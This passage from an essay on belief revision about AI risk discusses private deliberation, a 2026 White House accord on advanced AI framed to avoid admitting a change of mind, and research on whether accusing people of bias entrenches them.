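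Private discussion can also make it easier to revise a stance, because people can try out a doubt without being quoted. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, committing to a view didn't simplify people's thinking when they had no audience, which modestly supports this idea. But when sceptics and worried experts argued for weeks under aliases, most of the sceptics hardly changed their views. Privacy removes one reason to resist an argument, but the argument still has to be convincing. And when people do change their minds in private, the public still knows only their old opinion. A professional society could partly solve this by regularly publishing its members' estimates anonymously, so that a general shift would be visible before any member had to announce a change of mind.

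### Accepting the substance under another name

Politicians often can't use these methods, because their opponents will quote any concession. They can instead adopt a policy that people worried about AI risk recommend and give a different reason for it. Some commentators think this happened with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" about two weeks before the signing, according to Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Nvidia and OpenAI then signed the accord at the White House. It commits each company to controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

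The blogger Zvi thinks the key to success was "to call the whole operation something else". He says both sides could get what they wanted because one cared mostly about how the agreement sounded and the other cared about what it contained. He also says that Trump panics at words such as "pause" and "slow down", but that basic safety measures are compatible with an aggressively pro-AI policy, because a disaster would help nobody. The administration had even renamed AI itself, which it prefers to call "Super Intelligence".

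The rival reading is that nobody's beliefs changed. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that he praised the industry's "self-policing" after the event. The accord is 308 words long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" when a reporter asked whether it was binding. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said it lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that companies had accepted under President Biden.

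The accord fits the rival reading at least as well. It mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI models that hack into other systems, but not human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Someone could support every line of it and still think extinction was a hoax. Basu also reports that in May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House, the administration considered reviewing advanced models before release, then weakened the plan when David Sacks and industry leaders warned about delays. The administration had therefore been open to some precautions months before the accord, and signing it in September didn't require a change of mind.

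Zvi's explanation doesn't require a confession. It shows how people who disagree about the danger could agree on what to do, which may be more useful. After the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. But the White House didn't directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. A better test of the administration's beliefs would be whether it supported a precaution that slowed American companies down.

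The drawback of renaming a concession is that it leaves the original dismissal in place. People who trusted the president when he called the danger a hoax have no reason to change their minds, and may oppose stricter measures later. Basu reports that people inside AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. If that happened, his supporters would find it harder to take such warnings seriously, even if they had never said anything about AI.

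### Telling people they are biased

A critic who tells a sceptic that she is only protecting her reputation makes it harder for her to save face, because he is asking her to admit both a mistake and a character flaw. This could well make her more defensive, but there is little direct evidence that such accusations entrench people.

The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues tested a fairly similar situation. Among participants who had already stated a view and expected to defend it to a conservative, those who were more socially anxious had simpler and more one-sided thoughts (the correlation between anxiety and complexity was −0.46). Since most participants leaned liberal, many probably expected disagreement. But the result comes from only about 40 people, who expected a conversation rather than an accusation of bias.

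Pronin and colleagues found that telling students about a common bias didn't eliminate it, but their study doesn't show that the warning made it worse. Critics may also overestimate how often people become more committed to a view when it is challenged. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and found no issue on which a correction reliably made people more convinced of the error. This finding may not apply to accusations of bias, which give people an opinion about themselves rather than a fact to consider.

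Researchers could test whether accusing people of bias makes them less likely to revise their views. They could give public sceptics and public warners the same new evidence, and tell a randomly chosen half of each group that their past statements had probably biased them. If those people changed their estimates less than the others, the accusation would be making revision harder. Researchers could also ask a separate set of participants, before showing them the evidence, what result would change their minds. Critics can already ask experts this question, and experts can answer it without first agreeing that they are biased.
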